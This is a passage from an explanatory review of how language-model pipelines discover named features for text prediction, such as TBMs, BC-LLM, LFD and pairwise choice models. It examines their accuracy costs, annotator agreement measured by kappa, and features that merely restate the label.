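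Three of the researchers then read the features for six of the datasets and voted on their faults. They judged 25% to be redundant, 9% too hard to measure, 6% subjective and 1% irrelevant. Another 15% had a fault they call leakage, though "restating the label" is a better description, since the feature's definition is nearly the prediction question in other words. The features for the poems were poor in almost every respect except relevance, yet TBMs had their largest accuracy advantage over GPT-4 on the poems.

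Redundant features make a list harder to read, because someone who sees three versions of "food quality" has to work out whether they differ. A feature that restates the label is worse, because the explanation then amounts to "the prediction is positive because the text is positive."

In a separate check of whether people would assign the same values as GPT-4, students in a graduate AI class answered the questions for two of the datasets, using the same descriptions and guides. For restaurant reviews, the median correlation between GPT-4's values and the students' was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For fake news it was 0.32. One of the troublesome features was "Fact Checking", for which GPT-4 asserted that articles could be fact-checked although it had no outside sources.

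On fake news, GPT-4 and the students gave the same answer only 55% of the time for the median feature, yet the pipeline classified 78% of the articles correctly. GPT-4's values were useful for prediction, but people who applied the same definitions often got different values. Readers can therefore understand what these features mean without being able to check their values reliably.

Later systems also learn from errors. In addition to the errors, Butler and colleagues tell the language model how often each feature applies in each class and how much accuracy drops without it. Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, tested whether seeing errors helps. In each round, their language model is shown pairs of cases that the current model ranked in the wrong order, such as a failed crowdfunding project with a predicted 62% chance of success and a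 successful one with 35%. It then proposes about 90 features, and the software selects up to ten from all the proposals so far.

Showing the errors during the search saved a lot of computation but improved the final list of features very little. A control version had the same number of proposals and saw the best past features, but not the errors. On book reviews, the search that used the errors needed three rounds to reach the level the control reached in 15, and on crowdfunding projects it needed four. Its final lead on book reviews, which Barlier and Skrlj single out as notable, was only 0.0052 in AUROC.

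### BC-LLM: replacing one feature at a time

TBMs keep every feature they accept, so an early mistake stays on the list. BC-LLM, which Feng and colleagues presented in 2024, fixes the number of features in advance and repeatedly reconsiders each one. Before it starts, a language model reduces every text to short keyphrases, such as "diabetes", and writes a first list of questions based on the most predictive keyphrases. Each update then goes as follows:

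1. Remove one feature from the list.
2. Split the training texts at random into a proposal half and a test half.
3. On the proposal half, find the keyphrases that best predict the label once the remaining features are taken into account.
4. Show those keyphrases to the language model, which proposes ten replacement questions and gives a probability for each.
5. Have the extractor answer the new questions for every text.
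6. Use the test half to decide whether one of them should replace the removed feature.

The whole proposal half is too long to fit in one prompt, so the keyphrases summarize it. An error-driven search instead gives the model a few difficult texts.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

α = min(1, p(test labels | proposal labels, new list) / p(test labels | proposal labels, old list)).

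With ten candidates, the formula also includes the probabilities that the language model gave them. Each p averages over many plausible sets of weights, so a feature gains little from fitting well with just one of them. A new list that makes the test labels more probable always replaces the current one, and a list that makes them one-fifth as probable replaces it 20% of the time. The method sometimes accepts a worse list so that the search doesn't settle on the first decent one. The share of updates in which a feature is on the list estimates how strongly the data support it.

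Feng and colleagues chose to split the data after considering two simpler designs. If the language model proposes questions without seeing any data, bad proposals can be rejected by testing them on the data, but most proposals are irrelevant and the search is slow. Showing the model all the data improves its proposals, but the acceptance probability is then 1, so even bad ones are never rejected. Splitting the data lets the model base its proposals on one part and leaves the rest for testing them independently.

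The test quickly becomes stricter as the number of texts grows, because the ratio multiplies the evidence from each text. Suppose a bad candidate lowers the log-probability of the correct label by an average of only 0.05 per text. With 200 texts in the test half, the ratio is e^(−10), so the candidate has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. The language model can therefore make many bad suggestions without ruining the list, as long as it sometimes makes a good one.

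### What the theorem promises

Feng and colleagues prove that, given enough training texts, a long search spends almost all its time on the best feature list of the chosen length. The best list is the one whose values, as the extractor assigns them, would make the labels most probable on average. This result holds even if the language model's estimates of which features matter are wrong or inconsistent.

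The proof assumes that a single best list exists and beats every other list by a fixed margin. Near-synonyms break this assumption: in one of the team's experiments, BC-LLM kept switching between versions of a question about smoking that fit the data equally well. The proof also requires the language model to propose a missing member of the best list with at least some minimum probability, whatever else is on the list. If the model never proposes a feature, BC-LLM cannot select it, however much data there is.

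The condition "in the long run" also matters, because the experiments made at most five passes through the list. The first pass took the best candidate each time, and the experiments kept the last 20 lists.

The theorem is also only about prediction, so it does not guarantee that the extractor's values match the definitions or that the features cause the outcome. A question that restates the label would probably be on the best list, so more data would make the search more likely to keep it.

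### How well BC-LLM worked

Feng and colleagues first used BC-LLM to distinguish bird species within 37 families, without telling the language model that the task was about species. Its average accuracy was 0.680, compared with 0.664 for ResNet (an ordinary image network), 0.658 for logistic regression on 312 human-annotated attributes, and 0.640 for a one-pass list based on the same kind of keyphrases. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval for BC-LLM runs from 0.614 to 0.747. An error-driven search was clearly lower at 0.538. But when the team replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error-driven search rose to 0.640 and the one-pass list fell to 0.583, so the ranking of the simpler methods depends on the language model.

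In a second test, the team took real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five questions, so they knew which questions a method should find. The questions included whether the note mentions smoking and whether it implies that the patient is unemployed. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that was given the five true questions. It also recovered more of the true questions than the one-pass and error-driven methods.

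The third test was at a hospital whose data science team already had a model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. That model used laboratory results and other tabular data and had an AUROC of 0.60. BC-LLM kept that model's risk score and added four questions about the clinical notes, which raised the AUROC to 0.64. The gain is uncertain because the interval for the 0.64, on 500 test patients, was 0.58 to 0.70. The one-pass and error-driven lists both had an AUROC of 0.59.

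Four clinicians rated each feature's relevance to readmission from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced it. They rated the questions that define the features, not the extractor's answers. BC-LLM's features averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged above 2.1. After learning which method had produced each feature, the clinicians noted that substance dependence often appears in notes but rarely in tabular data. They also liked features that pointed to something the hospital could do, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments.

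BC-LLM also makes the final model harder to read in one respect, because its prediction averages the formulas from all the feature lists it saved. In the hospital test, "history of drug use" was on 76% of the saved lists, "complex medical history" on 59% and "uncontrolled diabetes" on 41%. These percentages show uncertainty about which features belong in the model, which a single list would not, but a clinician can't calculate the averaged prediction on a card.

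### Comparing texts in pairs

All the searches described so far use the label to choose features. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) finds features without the label. A language model compares two texts at a time, describing how they differ and which is stronger on each point. A second call groups these descriptions into a shared list of features. A statistical model then uses the comparisons to estimate a score for every text on every feature.

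Let Δ be the first text's score on feature k minus the second text's score. The statistical model assumes that

P(the language model mentions feature k) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γₖ)

P(the first text wins, if it mentions feature k) = σ(Δ + β).

The term log(2 cosh Δ) is a smooth approximation of |Δ|, the size of the difference between the texts, so the language model is more likely to mention a feature on which the texts differ a lot. The parameter γₖ measures how readily the model mentions that feature in general, and β measures its bias toward whichever text comes first.

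If two complaint emails differ by 1.5 on "threatens escalation", with γₖ = −2 and β = 0.3, the language model mentions the feature with probability of about 0.39, compared with 0.21 if the emails had equal scores. When it mentions the feature, it picks the more threatening email with probability 0.86 if that email comes first and 0.77 if it comes second. Fitting the model to many comparisons separates real differences between emails from this bias toward the first one. The method then drops features whose scores are too noisy to trust.

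Arnaudo and colleagues prove that the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of texts grows. The theorem covers a single feature and assumes that the language model compares every pair of texts. In practice, the model compares only some pairs.

A test of the method used 200 generated cover letters with 16 planted qualities, such as years of experience and open-source work. The method recovered all 16. GPT-5.4 recovered 13 when it read all the letters at once and proposed features directly. The method cost $3.45, compared with $0.26 for direct prompting. The comparison used only one full run.

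Direct prompting still found only 13 of the 16 planted qualities after more scoring, so it had failed to discover the other three. The pairwise features also recovered all 16 when a language model scored them directly several times. Reading the letters in pairs therefore explains most of the improvement in recovery. The filter and the statistical scores mainly made the list cleaner. Before filtering, only 14 of 32 features tracked exactly one planted quality when the language model scored them directly. After filtering and statistical scoring, 16 of 21 did.

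The advantage was smaller on real data. Arnaudo and colleagues used arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark replies that changed their minds, and predicted which of two replies had succeeded. Their 16 filtered features gave an accuracy of 62.1%. A list of 16 features that GPT-5.4 wrote from only a description of the task gave 61.3%, and 42 features that it proposed after reading a sample of the data gave 59.9%. Reply length alone gave 59.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

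The lists differed more in how many distinct qualities they covered. The 16 features written without data overlapped so much that they amounted to about four independent qualities, while the 16 discovered features amounted to between six and eight. A long list of sensibly named features can therefore contain much less information than its length suggests.

Pairwise scores have their own drawback for readability, because each score only places a reply relative to others in the collection. A person can't check a score of 1.3 for "structured rebuttals" by reading that reply alone. They can check whether one reply has a more structured rebuttal than another, but the score combines many such comparisons.

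### Selecting by accuracy favors the label

A search that keeps whichever features improve accuracy will tend to keep ones that restate the label, because few other features predict it as well. Once the search has kept such a feature, more specific features improve accuracy little, so the search may reject them.

Ludan and colleagues ran their TBM system five times to predict star ratings from restaurant reviews, and the mean squared errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two best runs both included features that restated the label, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". The best run was about as accurate as fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which had an error of 0.30. A team that kept the most accurate of the five runs would have chosen a list that explains the rating partly by the restaurant's overall quality.

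The same thing happened in the first round of HACHI on head injuries, which had an AUROC of 0.92. One of its five features was "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover from a CT scan, but the model was meant to help them decide whether to order that scan. Feng and colleagues found that many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another feature, whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness), described how staff wrote the note rather than the child's condition. After the team removed the children who already had scan results and required every question to be about the patient, AUROC fell to 0.90.

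The readable names helped the clinicians find both problems by looking at a list of five features. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would have seemed excellent. But this kind of review works only if someone who knows the subject reads the list and is willing to give up some accuracy. The HACHI teams spent one to two hours on each round of review.

Some of the teams' other corrections made the features more precise. In the kidney project, the clinicians worried that different doctors would answer vague questions differently, so they required each question to include examples. A question about major surgery, with an expected blood loss of more than 500 ml as one example, replaced "Need blood transfusion" and "high-risk surgery". AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 in the first period and fell from 0.77 to 0.76 in the later one, so the extra precision did almost no harm to prediction.

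The head-injury team also made a more questionable correction. When a normal consciousness score appeared to raise the risk of brain injury, the team changed the search to accept only features whose weights had the sign that the language model predicted. The new list made more clinical sense and had the same AUROC. But an unexpected sign can also point to a problem in the data or the extractor, and rejecting such features makes the problem harder to notice.

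### Different runs return different lists

Two runs on the same texts can produce different features because language models don't always give the same reply to the same prompt, and many searches split the data at random. The differences are often modest. For example, most of the five TBM runs on restaurant reviews found features for food, service, atmosphere and menu variety, and these tended to have large weights.

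*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a system that tells apart the written reasoning of different language models. Five runs produced 93 features in total, and most of the themes appeared in at least four runs. After the first few updates, many features had appeared in only one or two runs, but the lists became more alike as the search continued. Accuracy averaged 97.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

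Feature lists generated in a single pass have no later rounds in which to converge. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five lists of concepts for the same 100 kinds of images and found that the lists overlapped only moderately, differing in wording and in how specific the concepts were.

When features are correlated, the choice between them will be somewhat unstable. In the complaint example, one run might choose "mentions a deadline" and another "threatens escalation", because customers who do one often do the other. Both lists could predict equally well but lead to different explanations for the same customer. A feature missing from the list may still matter, since another run might have included it.

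Running the search several times at least shows how uncertain the choice of features is. BC-LLM reports how often each feature appeared, and the HACHI teams ran their search with several random seeds and compared the results. A team can instead choose one list of features and keep it. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how consistently language models identify themes in customer feedback, finds that a fixed set of categories stabilized later answers. It warns, however, that rebuilding the categories could make the answers unstable again, and that a repeatable result can contain the same error every time.

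Expert review adds variation that rerunning with different random seeds doesn't measure. The people who guided HACHI all worked at the same institution, and Feng and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a different team would have ended up with similar features.

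## How much accuracy does the feature layer cost?

Several teams report that their pipelines match or beat models given the whole text, even though the second model in a pipeline gets only the extracted features, such as ten answers about the text. An ideal model should predict less well from those answers because they contain less information than the text, but real models also differ in how much labeled data they learn from and how well they use it.

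### Why a loss is expected

Any prediction from features is also a prediction from the text, because the two stages together are one particular rule for getting from the text to a prediction. The best possible rule for the text is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible rule for the features. Information theorists call the general form of this result the data processing inequality:

I(label; features) ≤ I(label; text),

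where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The language model's general knowledge doesn't get around this limit, because the best rule for the text could use the same knowledge.

Suppose 100 complaint emails all mention a deadline, cite no law and report earlier contact, and 52 of the customers who sent them go to the regulator. A model given only those three features must make the same prediction for every email, so it can be correct for at most 52 of them. Now suppose 40 of the emails are furious and 60 are courteous, and 28 of the furious customers and 24 of the courteous ones go to the regulator. A model that also uses tone predicts "yes" for the furious emails and "no" for the courteous ones. It is correct for the 28 furious customers who go and the 36 courteous customers who don't, or 64 in total.

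The number of features rarely limits accuracy. Ten yes/no features can sort texts into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, far more than are needed to predict a yes/no label, and seven could in principle separate 77 categories. Accuracy falls because the differences the features capture don't match the differences between labels, or because the extractor assigns wrong values. Using a weighted sum of the features can reduce accuracy slightly more, since it can't set the prediction separately for every combination of answers.

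### Why the pipeline can still win

In practice, nobody has the best possible rule for predicting from a text, because models learn from limited data. A few hundred labeled texts can be used to estimate ten weights much more accurately than the thousands or millions of parameters in a larger model. This helps explain why Text Bottleneck Models, trained mostly on 250 texts per task, averaged 0.890 on four datasets where the fine-tuned DeBERTa model averaged 0.747. A small training set doesn't always favor features, and they lose accuracy where a trained text model can learn the task well. On x-ray categories, for example, CHiLL's AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.991 for BERT.

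A direct prompt, in which the language model reads the text and names the label itself, uses the whole text but usually no labeled examples, so the model has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the label's name. The second model in a pipeline learns from labeled data how the dataset's builders applied that name. Labeled data can improve accuracy considerably. In a comparison by Khrapunova, an AI engineer, trained models of the BERT family were about 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o and two open-weight models prompted without training on the task. The comparison covered news topics and bank customers' queries, and the gap was larger on the queries, which have finer categories.

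A pipeline that beats a direct prompt may still lose accuracy through its feature layer. The first stage may discard information, while learning from labels in the second stage more than makes up for the loss. Measuring the loss from the feature layer alone requires comparing the pipeline with a model that learned from the same labels but read the text itself.

### Ten evolved features against a direct prompt

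Butler and colleagues compared their features with a direct prompt on three tasks. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose features, extract their values and answer the direct prompt. For each task, they took 500 texts, set aside 100 for testing, and ran 15 rounds of search for ten yes/no features. A logistic regression then predicted the label from these features. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three random train/test splits. "Single-pass features" are those the model wrote before any feedback.

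| Method | News topics (4 classes) | Emotions (7 classes) | Credit risk (2 classes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved features | 81.3 | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| Single-pass features | 82.7 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Direct prompt | 89.7 | 38.7 | 50.7 | 59.7 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 80.0 | 31.3 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

The evolved features have the best average, but their lead over the direct prompt comes entirely from the credit risk task. On the other two tasks, the direct prompt averages about 64% and the evolved features about 61%.

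Butler and colleagues attribute the news result to the categories, which are well separated and have self-explanatory names such as "Sports", so a language model can apply them without training. The emotion labels are less obvious because they merge 28 fine-grained emotions into seven, and the name "surprise" doesn't show which of the 28 it covers.

The feature definitions also limit how well this pipeline handles emotions. The prompt restricted the model to proposing concrete features that need no subjective judgment, so several of the ten are close to word lists, such as one for worry ("nervous, worried, anxious, scared, terrified"). A reader can check such a feature in seconds, but it misses a comment that expresses fear without using any of those words.

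On credit risk, prompting the model directly was barely more accurate than random guessing. Butler and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to call most applicants risky (81% of a balanced test set), but that alone doesn't explain such a low score. A model with the same bias could still be right 69% of the time if it flagged every risky applicant. This model flagged 80% to 84% of the risky applicants and 74% to 86% of the others. Its answers carried almost no information about risk, so correcting for the bias would not have made them accurate.

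Butler and colleagues did not include an ordinary classifier trained on the original columns, which would have been a natural comparison because the credit texts were tables of numbers written out in words. Word counts are a weak substitute because they treat "41" and "42" as unrelated words. The result shows that ten learned thresholds beat an untrained language model at judging credit tables, but it provides little evidence about how much accuracy a feature layer loses on prose.

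### What 100 test cases can show

Small test sets make several of these differences hard to interpret. If a method's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent test cases has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 100 cases, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points for an accuracy of 81.3%, 4.6 for 69.0% and 4.9 for 41.0%. The standard error of a difference between two methods is larger. For the two emotion results, it is about 6.9 points if the methods' errors are unrelated, and the measured difference is only 2.3 points.

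If the test sets of the three splits had no texts in common, averaging over their 300 cases would lower the standard error of the emotion difference to about 4.0 points, still well above the 2.3-point difference itself. On the same assumption, the 8.4-point gap on news is nearly three times its standard error, and the 18.3-point gap on credit risk is more than four times. The true standard errors are a little larger, because random test sets drawn from the same 500 texts overlap somewhat. But if the two methods tend to fail on the same texts, the comparison is more precise than this calculation assumes.

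The credit result is therefore secure and the news result probably is too, but the emotion result doesn't show which method is better. The test set would need about 3,600 texts for a 2.3-point difference at that accuracy to reach twice its standard error.

Accuracy on emotions varied between splits by only 1.6 points with evolved features and by 6.2 with single-pass ones. Butler and colleagues also suggest, based on this difference, that the search makes features more robust. But a spread of 1.6 points over three splits is probably luck, because randomly sampling 100 texts should by itself produce a spread of 4 to 5 points.

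The evolved features may also have had an unfair advantage. Butler and colleagues assume 500 training texts in every round of the search when they count language model calls, but an 80/20 split leaves only 400 for training. If the search used all 500, it chose features using some of the texts that later served as test cases.

### Against embeddings and word counts

Balek and colleagues came closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost by using the feature layer, because they compared their features with a model that takes the text as input and learns from the same labels. Llama 2, running locally, scored scientific abstracts on 62 features that the team had chosen. Of these, 57 cover the discipline or the type of research, and the other five are qualities such as rigor and novelty. The main comparison was with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, which turns each abstract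 into 768 unnamed numbers. The two tasks were to predict whether a paper on coronaviruses was cited more than the median and what grade, from 1 to 5, a jury of experts gave a Czech research article.

| Input to the prediction | Citations (accuracy) | Expert grade (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 62 features | 0.597 | 0.355 |
| SciBERT, 768 dimensions | 0.625 | 0.408 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.625 | 0.343 |
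| Word counts and features together | 0.653 | 0.393 |
| Naive guess | 0.502 | 0.180 |

In their abstract, Balek and colleagues call the performance of the features "similar" to SciBERT's. The features scored 2.8 points lower for citations and 5.3 lower for grades, and with roughly 600 and 400 test abstracts, either gap could be due to chance. But the features did worse on both tasks, and the gaps look larger because no method improved much on the naive guess. SciBERT beat it by 12.3 points for citations and 22.8 for grades, and the features' improvement was nearly a quarter smaller on each task. Using the features did reduce the number of inputs from 768 to 62, all of them named.

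For three more datasets, Balek and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the features and compared them only with word counts. The results vary widely:

- Bank customers' queries, sorted into 77 intents: the features reached 59% accuracy and word counts 77%. One feature was the "intent category", with values such as "activate_my_card", so the features did much worse even though one of them nearly restates the label.
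- Posts from a white supremacist forum: the features reached 65% and word counts 87%. Accuracy is misleading here, because a classifier that never flags anything also scores 87%. The features found 54% of the hate speech and word counts found 14%, at the price of many more false alarms.
- Reports of food recalls, sorted by hazard: the features reached 93% and word counts 91%. The most useful features included "hazard type", which Balek and colleagues describe as the language model's attempt to assess the label itself.

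In the food result, the feature layer appears to lose no accuracy, but the language model may have done much of the predicting in one opaque answer. A feature layer can always avoid losing accuracy by including the language model's own prediction as a feature, but it then explains very little.

Malberg, Mosca and Groh (2024) report a more favorable overall result for FELIX, a system that also has a language model generate the features. It did better than word counts, embeddings, direct prompting and a fine-tuned text classifier across five classification tasks. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because none of those methods makes the best possible use of the text. They also report that FELIX learns efficiently from small samples, where a short list of features should help most. The fine-tuned classifier could narrow the gap with more labeled texts.

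### What the features add to other inputs

The features can also be added to word counts and embeddings rather than replace them. Barlier and Skrlj tested this on three tasks: predicting whether a crowdfunding project succeeded, whether readers found a book review helpful, and whether a programming question was of high quality. Each task had 60,000 to 80,000 cases, so sampling error is very small. Every model also received ordinary data such as the funding goal or the star rating, and the second model was a collection of decision trees. The table gives the AUROC.

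| Added to the ordinary data | Crowdfunding | Book reviews | Programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| Word counts | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| Embeddings | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| 10 features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Features and word counts | 0.766 | 0.845 | 0.960 |
| Features and embeddings | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.961 |
| All three | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.970 |

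Adding features to embeddings improved every result, and so did adding embeddings to features. Each therefore gave the second model information it could not get from the other. Combining word counts, embeddings and features did best on every task. Barlier and Skrlj conclude that this combination beats any subset, but they don't report results for word counts and embeddings without the features, which would show how much the features add to the other two.

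The comparison somewhat favors the features. Barlier and Skrlj compressed the word counts and the embeddings to 50 numbers each, which discards information, and the embeddings came from a small model. They chose the ten features by searching through hundreds of candidates, and the search seems to have used the same split of the data as the final scores, which would slightly inflate the features' scores.

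Even so, the gains from combining are good evidence that ten features leave out usable information. On programming questions, the full combination raised AUROC from 0.932 to 0.970. But it also gives up the pipeline's main attraction, interpretability, because each prediction then depends partly on numbers that don't correspond to named features.

### Where the cost is small and where it is large

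The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) tested a method called LFD on ten tasks, with 1,000 texts for each. On loan applications, a model using three features came within 1.5 points of the best model that used an embedding. On sarcasm and fake reviews, the features were far behind. The table lists these results with others from the studies above and one on persuasion from Arnaudo and colleagues.

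| Task | Features (accuracy, %) | Compared with | Gap in points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply changed someone's mind | 62.6 | 61.6 (embedding) | +1.0 | Arnaudo and colleagues |
| Loan applications | 77.5 | 79.0 (embedding) | −1.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Expert grade of an article | 35.5 | 40.8 (embedding) | −5.3 | Balek and colleagues |
| News topics | 81.3 | 89.7 (direct prompt) | −8.4 | Butler and colleagues |
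| Sarcasm | 57.5 | 75.0 (embedding) | −17.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Bank queries, 77 intents | 59 | 77 (word counts) | −18 | Balek and colleagues |
| Fake reviews | 60.0 | 87.0 (embedding) | −27.0 | Wang and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues tested each task on a single split, so the gap on loan applications could easily be chance, but the gaps on sarcasm and fake reviews are too large for that. They conclude, as the table also suggests, that named features work best when people can state the signal as rules, and lose the most accuracy when it depends on context, tone or how several cues interact.

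Named features can miss even a fairly simple signal, as they did with fake reviews. The 22 LFD features reached 60% accuracy, while a simple model that used just 22 words reached 74%. Real and fake reviews evidently differ partly in word choice, which a computer can count but people are unlikely to list as a feature of the text.

Sarcasm is also hard because a feature such as "the tone is ironic", which would surely help, almost restates the label, and readers often disagree about whether it applies. LFD rejects features on which two language models disagree too often. So the features that would recover the lost accuracy are often ones a person could not check.

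Sorting bank queries into 77 narrow categories requires many fine distinctions, which general properties such as "contains a question" or "mentions a card" don't capture. This difficulty doesn't fit a simple contrast between rules and tone, because a question about a lost card is literal. News topics are literal too, and using the features still lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

In predicting which of two replies had changed a Reddit user's mind, 29 features did about as well as an embedding of 3,072 numbers, while the direct prompt was only 56.9% accurate. This looks like an exception in the other direction, since one would expect persuasion to depend on tone. However, Arnaudo and colleagues found that features about evidence and examples had stronger links with success than features about tone, and that the link for a confrontational tone was too weak to distinguish from chance. The feature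 layer also had little accuracy to lose, because the text contains so little information about the outcome. Even the best method, which used more than 3,000 hand-designed inputs, reached only 63.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

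## Do the features mean what their names say, or do they restate the answer?

A pipeline can predict well even when its features don't explain its predictions. The language model may assign values that don't match the features' written definitions, which researchers can test by having independent readers assign the values again. A feature may also just restate the label it is meant to help predict.

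### "Is the patient at risk of death?"

McInerney and colleagues use the question of whether a patient is at risk of death as an example of restating the label. In a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital, the answer would probably be one of the best predictors, but a doctor who reads "high risk of death, because the patient is at risk of death" learns nothing about the patient. Someone still has to explain which parts of the record led to the answer. McInerney and colleagues therefore recommend questions whose answers correlate with the outcome but are distinct from it.

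They followed this advice in their x-ray task by dropping two categories, consolidation and pleural effusion, because the radiologist's list already contained a question about each. But they kept enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart) among the 12 remaining categories, even though the radiologist's only question for it was "Does this patient have an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette?" Unsurprisingly, that question got the highest weight, so the category has a perfect score for agreement between the weights and the radiologist's expectations. Without this category, the average agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.64.

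A feature can have one of these problems without the other. It is easy to check whether a text "mentions sports terminology", but this feature explains little if the task is to recognize sports news. When the task is to predict an abstract's citation count, novelty is clearly different from the answer but hard to check.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Content analysts often measure agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa:

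κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of texts on which the readers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each reader gave as many "yes" answers as they actually did but assigned them to texts at random.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare features. Suppose two people read the same 100 complaint emails and each finds five that threaten legal action, but only one email is on both lists. They agree on 92 emails, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

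Researchers often interpret kappa with a 1977 scale, reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), a study of arguments in US court opinions. On this scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". Language models can reach almost perfect agreement when the categories are well defined. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests by format, and every pair of models had a kappa above 0.9.

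### How LFD screens features during the search

Wang and colleagues published LFD (LLM-assisted Feature Discovery) in May 2026. It checks each candidate feature before accepting it, whereas most pipelines check features after the search, if at all. The paper defines a feature as interpretable if two independent readers, given only its definition, agree with a kappa of at least 0.70, and if its correlation with the label stays below a chosen limit.

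The search uses three language models from different companies:

1. Grok-4-fast-reasoning, the proposer, looks at texts with opposite labels and suggests features that could explain the difference.
2. GPT-4o-mini, the labeler, assigns a value for each suggested feature to every text.
3. DeepSeek-chat, the examiner, applies the same definitions without seeing the labeler's answers. LFD rejects any feature on which the two models have a kappa below 0.70.
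4. Software accepts a remaining feature only if it improves predictions on held-out texts beyond what the earlier features achieve.

The search ends when no candidate adds enough, and a final step removes features that turn out to be unnecessary.

The proposer first compares two random groups of texts, one for each label. The one to three features from this phase usually capture most of the signal. The proposer then compares matched pairs, which are similar texts with opposite labels, such as two emails about late refunds, only one of which led to a complaint to the regulator. The late refund can't explain the difference, so the proposer has to look for something more specific, such as a reference to a consumer law. Wang and colleagues choose pairs of medium similarity because near-duplicates tend to differ only in trivial ways, and very different texts have too little in common for a useful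 comparison.

LFD also restricts how the proposer can define a feature. Some features are text patterns that ordinary software can search for, such as a final game score. The others depend on meaning, such as whether a text invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative, and the proposer has to write a step-by-step reading procedure for them. The proposer may not suggest open questions such as "Is the tone ironic?"

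Wang and colleagues argue that the selection step also discourages features that restate the label. Once one such feature is on the list, another adds almost nothing to the predictions, so LFD rejects it. But LFD can still accept the first one. The limit on correlation with the label could prevent this, but Wang and colleagues switched it off in their experiments to see whether the rest of the design was enough. The accepted feature most correlated with the label detects a standard template in loan applications. Its correlation was 0.59, just below the limit of 0.60 that they would otherwise have used.

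### What a kappa of 0.70 guarantees

Under certain assumptions, the kappa between two models limits how often each can be wrong. Assume that every text has a correct value for the feature, which is "yes" for a share π of the texts. Assume also that both models have the same error rate η, whether the correct value is "yes" or "no", and that they make their errors independently.

The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

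Pₒ = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

Each model answers "yes" for a share q = π(1 − η) + (1 − π)η of the texts. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

κ = 1 − η(1 − η) / (q(1 − q)).

Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, κ can't exceed 1 − 4η(1 − η), which equals (1 − 2η)². If the models are right more often than wrong, it follows that

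η ≤ (1 − √κ) / 2.

For a kappa of 0.70, this limit is about 0.08, so each model assigns the wrong value to at most about 8% of the texts. Wang and colleagues then use a standard result about learning from noisy data to estimate how these errors affect predictions. The result bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one, and the errors multiply that bound by 1/(1 − 2η), which is at most 1.20 here. They call the analysis stylized and say it covers each feature separately, not the combined effect of errors in many features.

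An error rate of 8% or less can still be a problem for rare features. If the correct value is "yes" for only 5% of texts, a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of about 1.9%. But about 27% of the "yes" values would be wrong, because the correct value is "no" for most texts and even a small share of errors among them produces many false positives. People are most likely to see the "yes" values in an explanation.

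The weakest assumption is that the models make their errors independently. Two models that misread the same texts in the same way have a kappa of 1, no matter how many they misread. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so shared misreadings are likely.

### Results on ten tasks

Wang and colleagues compared LFD with Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs), Ludan and colleagues' system that adds features where its current model fails. The table shows balanced accuracy, with the number of features in parentheses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows a model that used a full embedding of 3,072 numbers.

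| Task | LFD | TBM | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of advertisements | 0.665 (22) | 0.540 (9) | 0.630 |
| Loan applications | 0.775 (3) | 0.700 (6) | 0.790 |
| Science and technology news | 0.855 (26) | 0.835 (9) | 0.895 |
| Gaslighting | 0.605 (17) | 0.530 (6) | 0.630 |
| Sports news | 0.885 (33) | 0.980 (2) | 0.980 |
| World news | 0.810 (23) | 0.830 (4) | 0.905 |
| Business news | 0.750 (20) | 0.795 (6) | 0.855 |
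| Consumer finance complaints | 0.565 (21) | 0.550 (5) | 0.600 |
| Sarcasm | 0.575 (15) | 0.705 (6) | 0.680 |
| Fake reviews | 0.600 (22) | 0.605 (9) | 0.860 |
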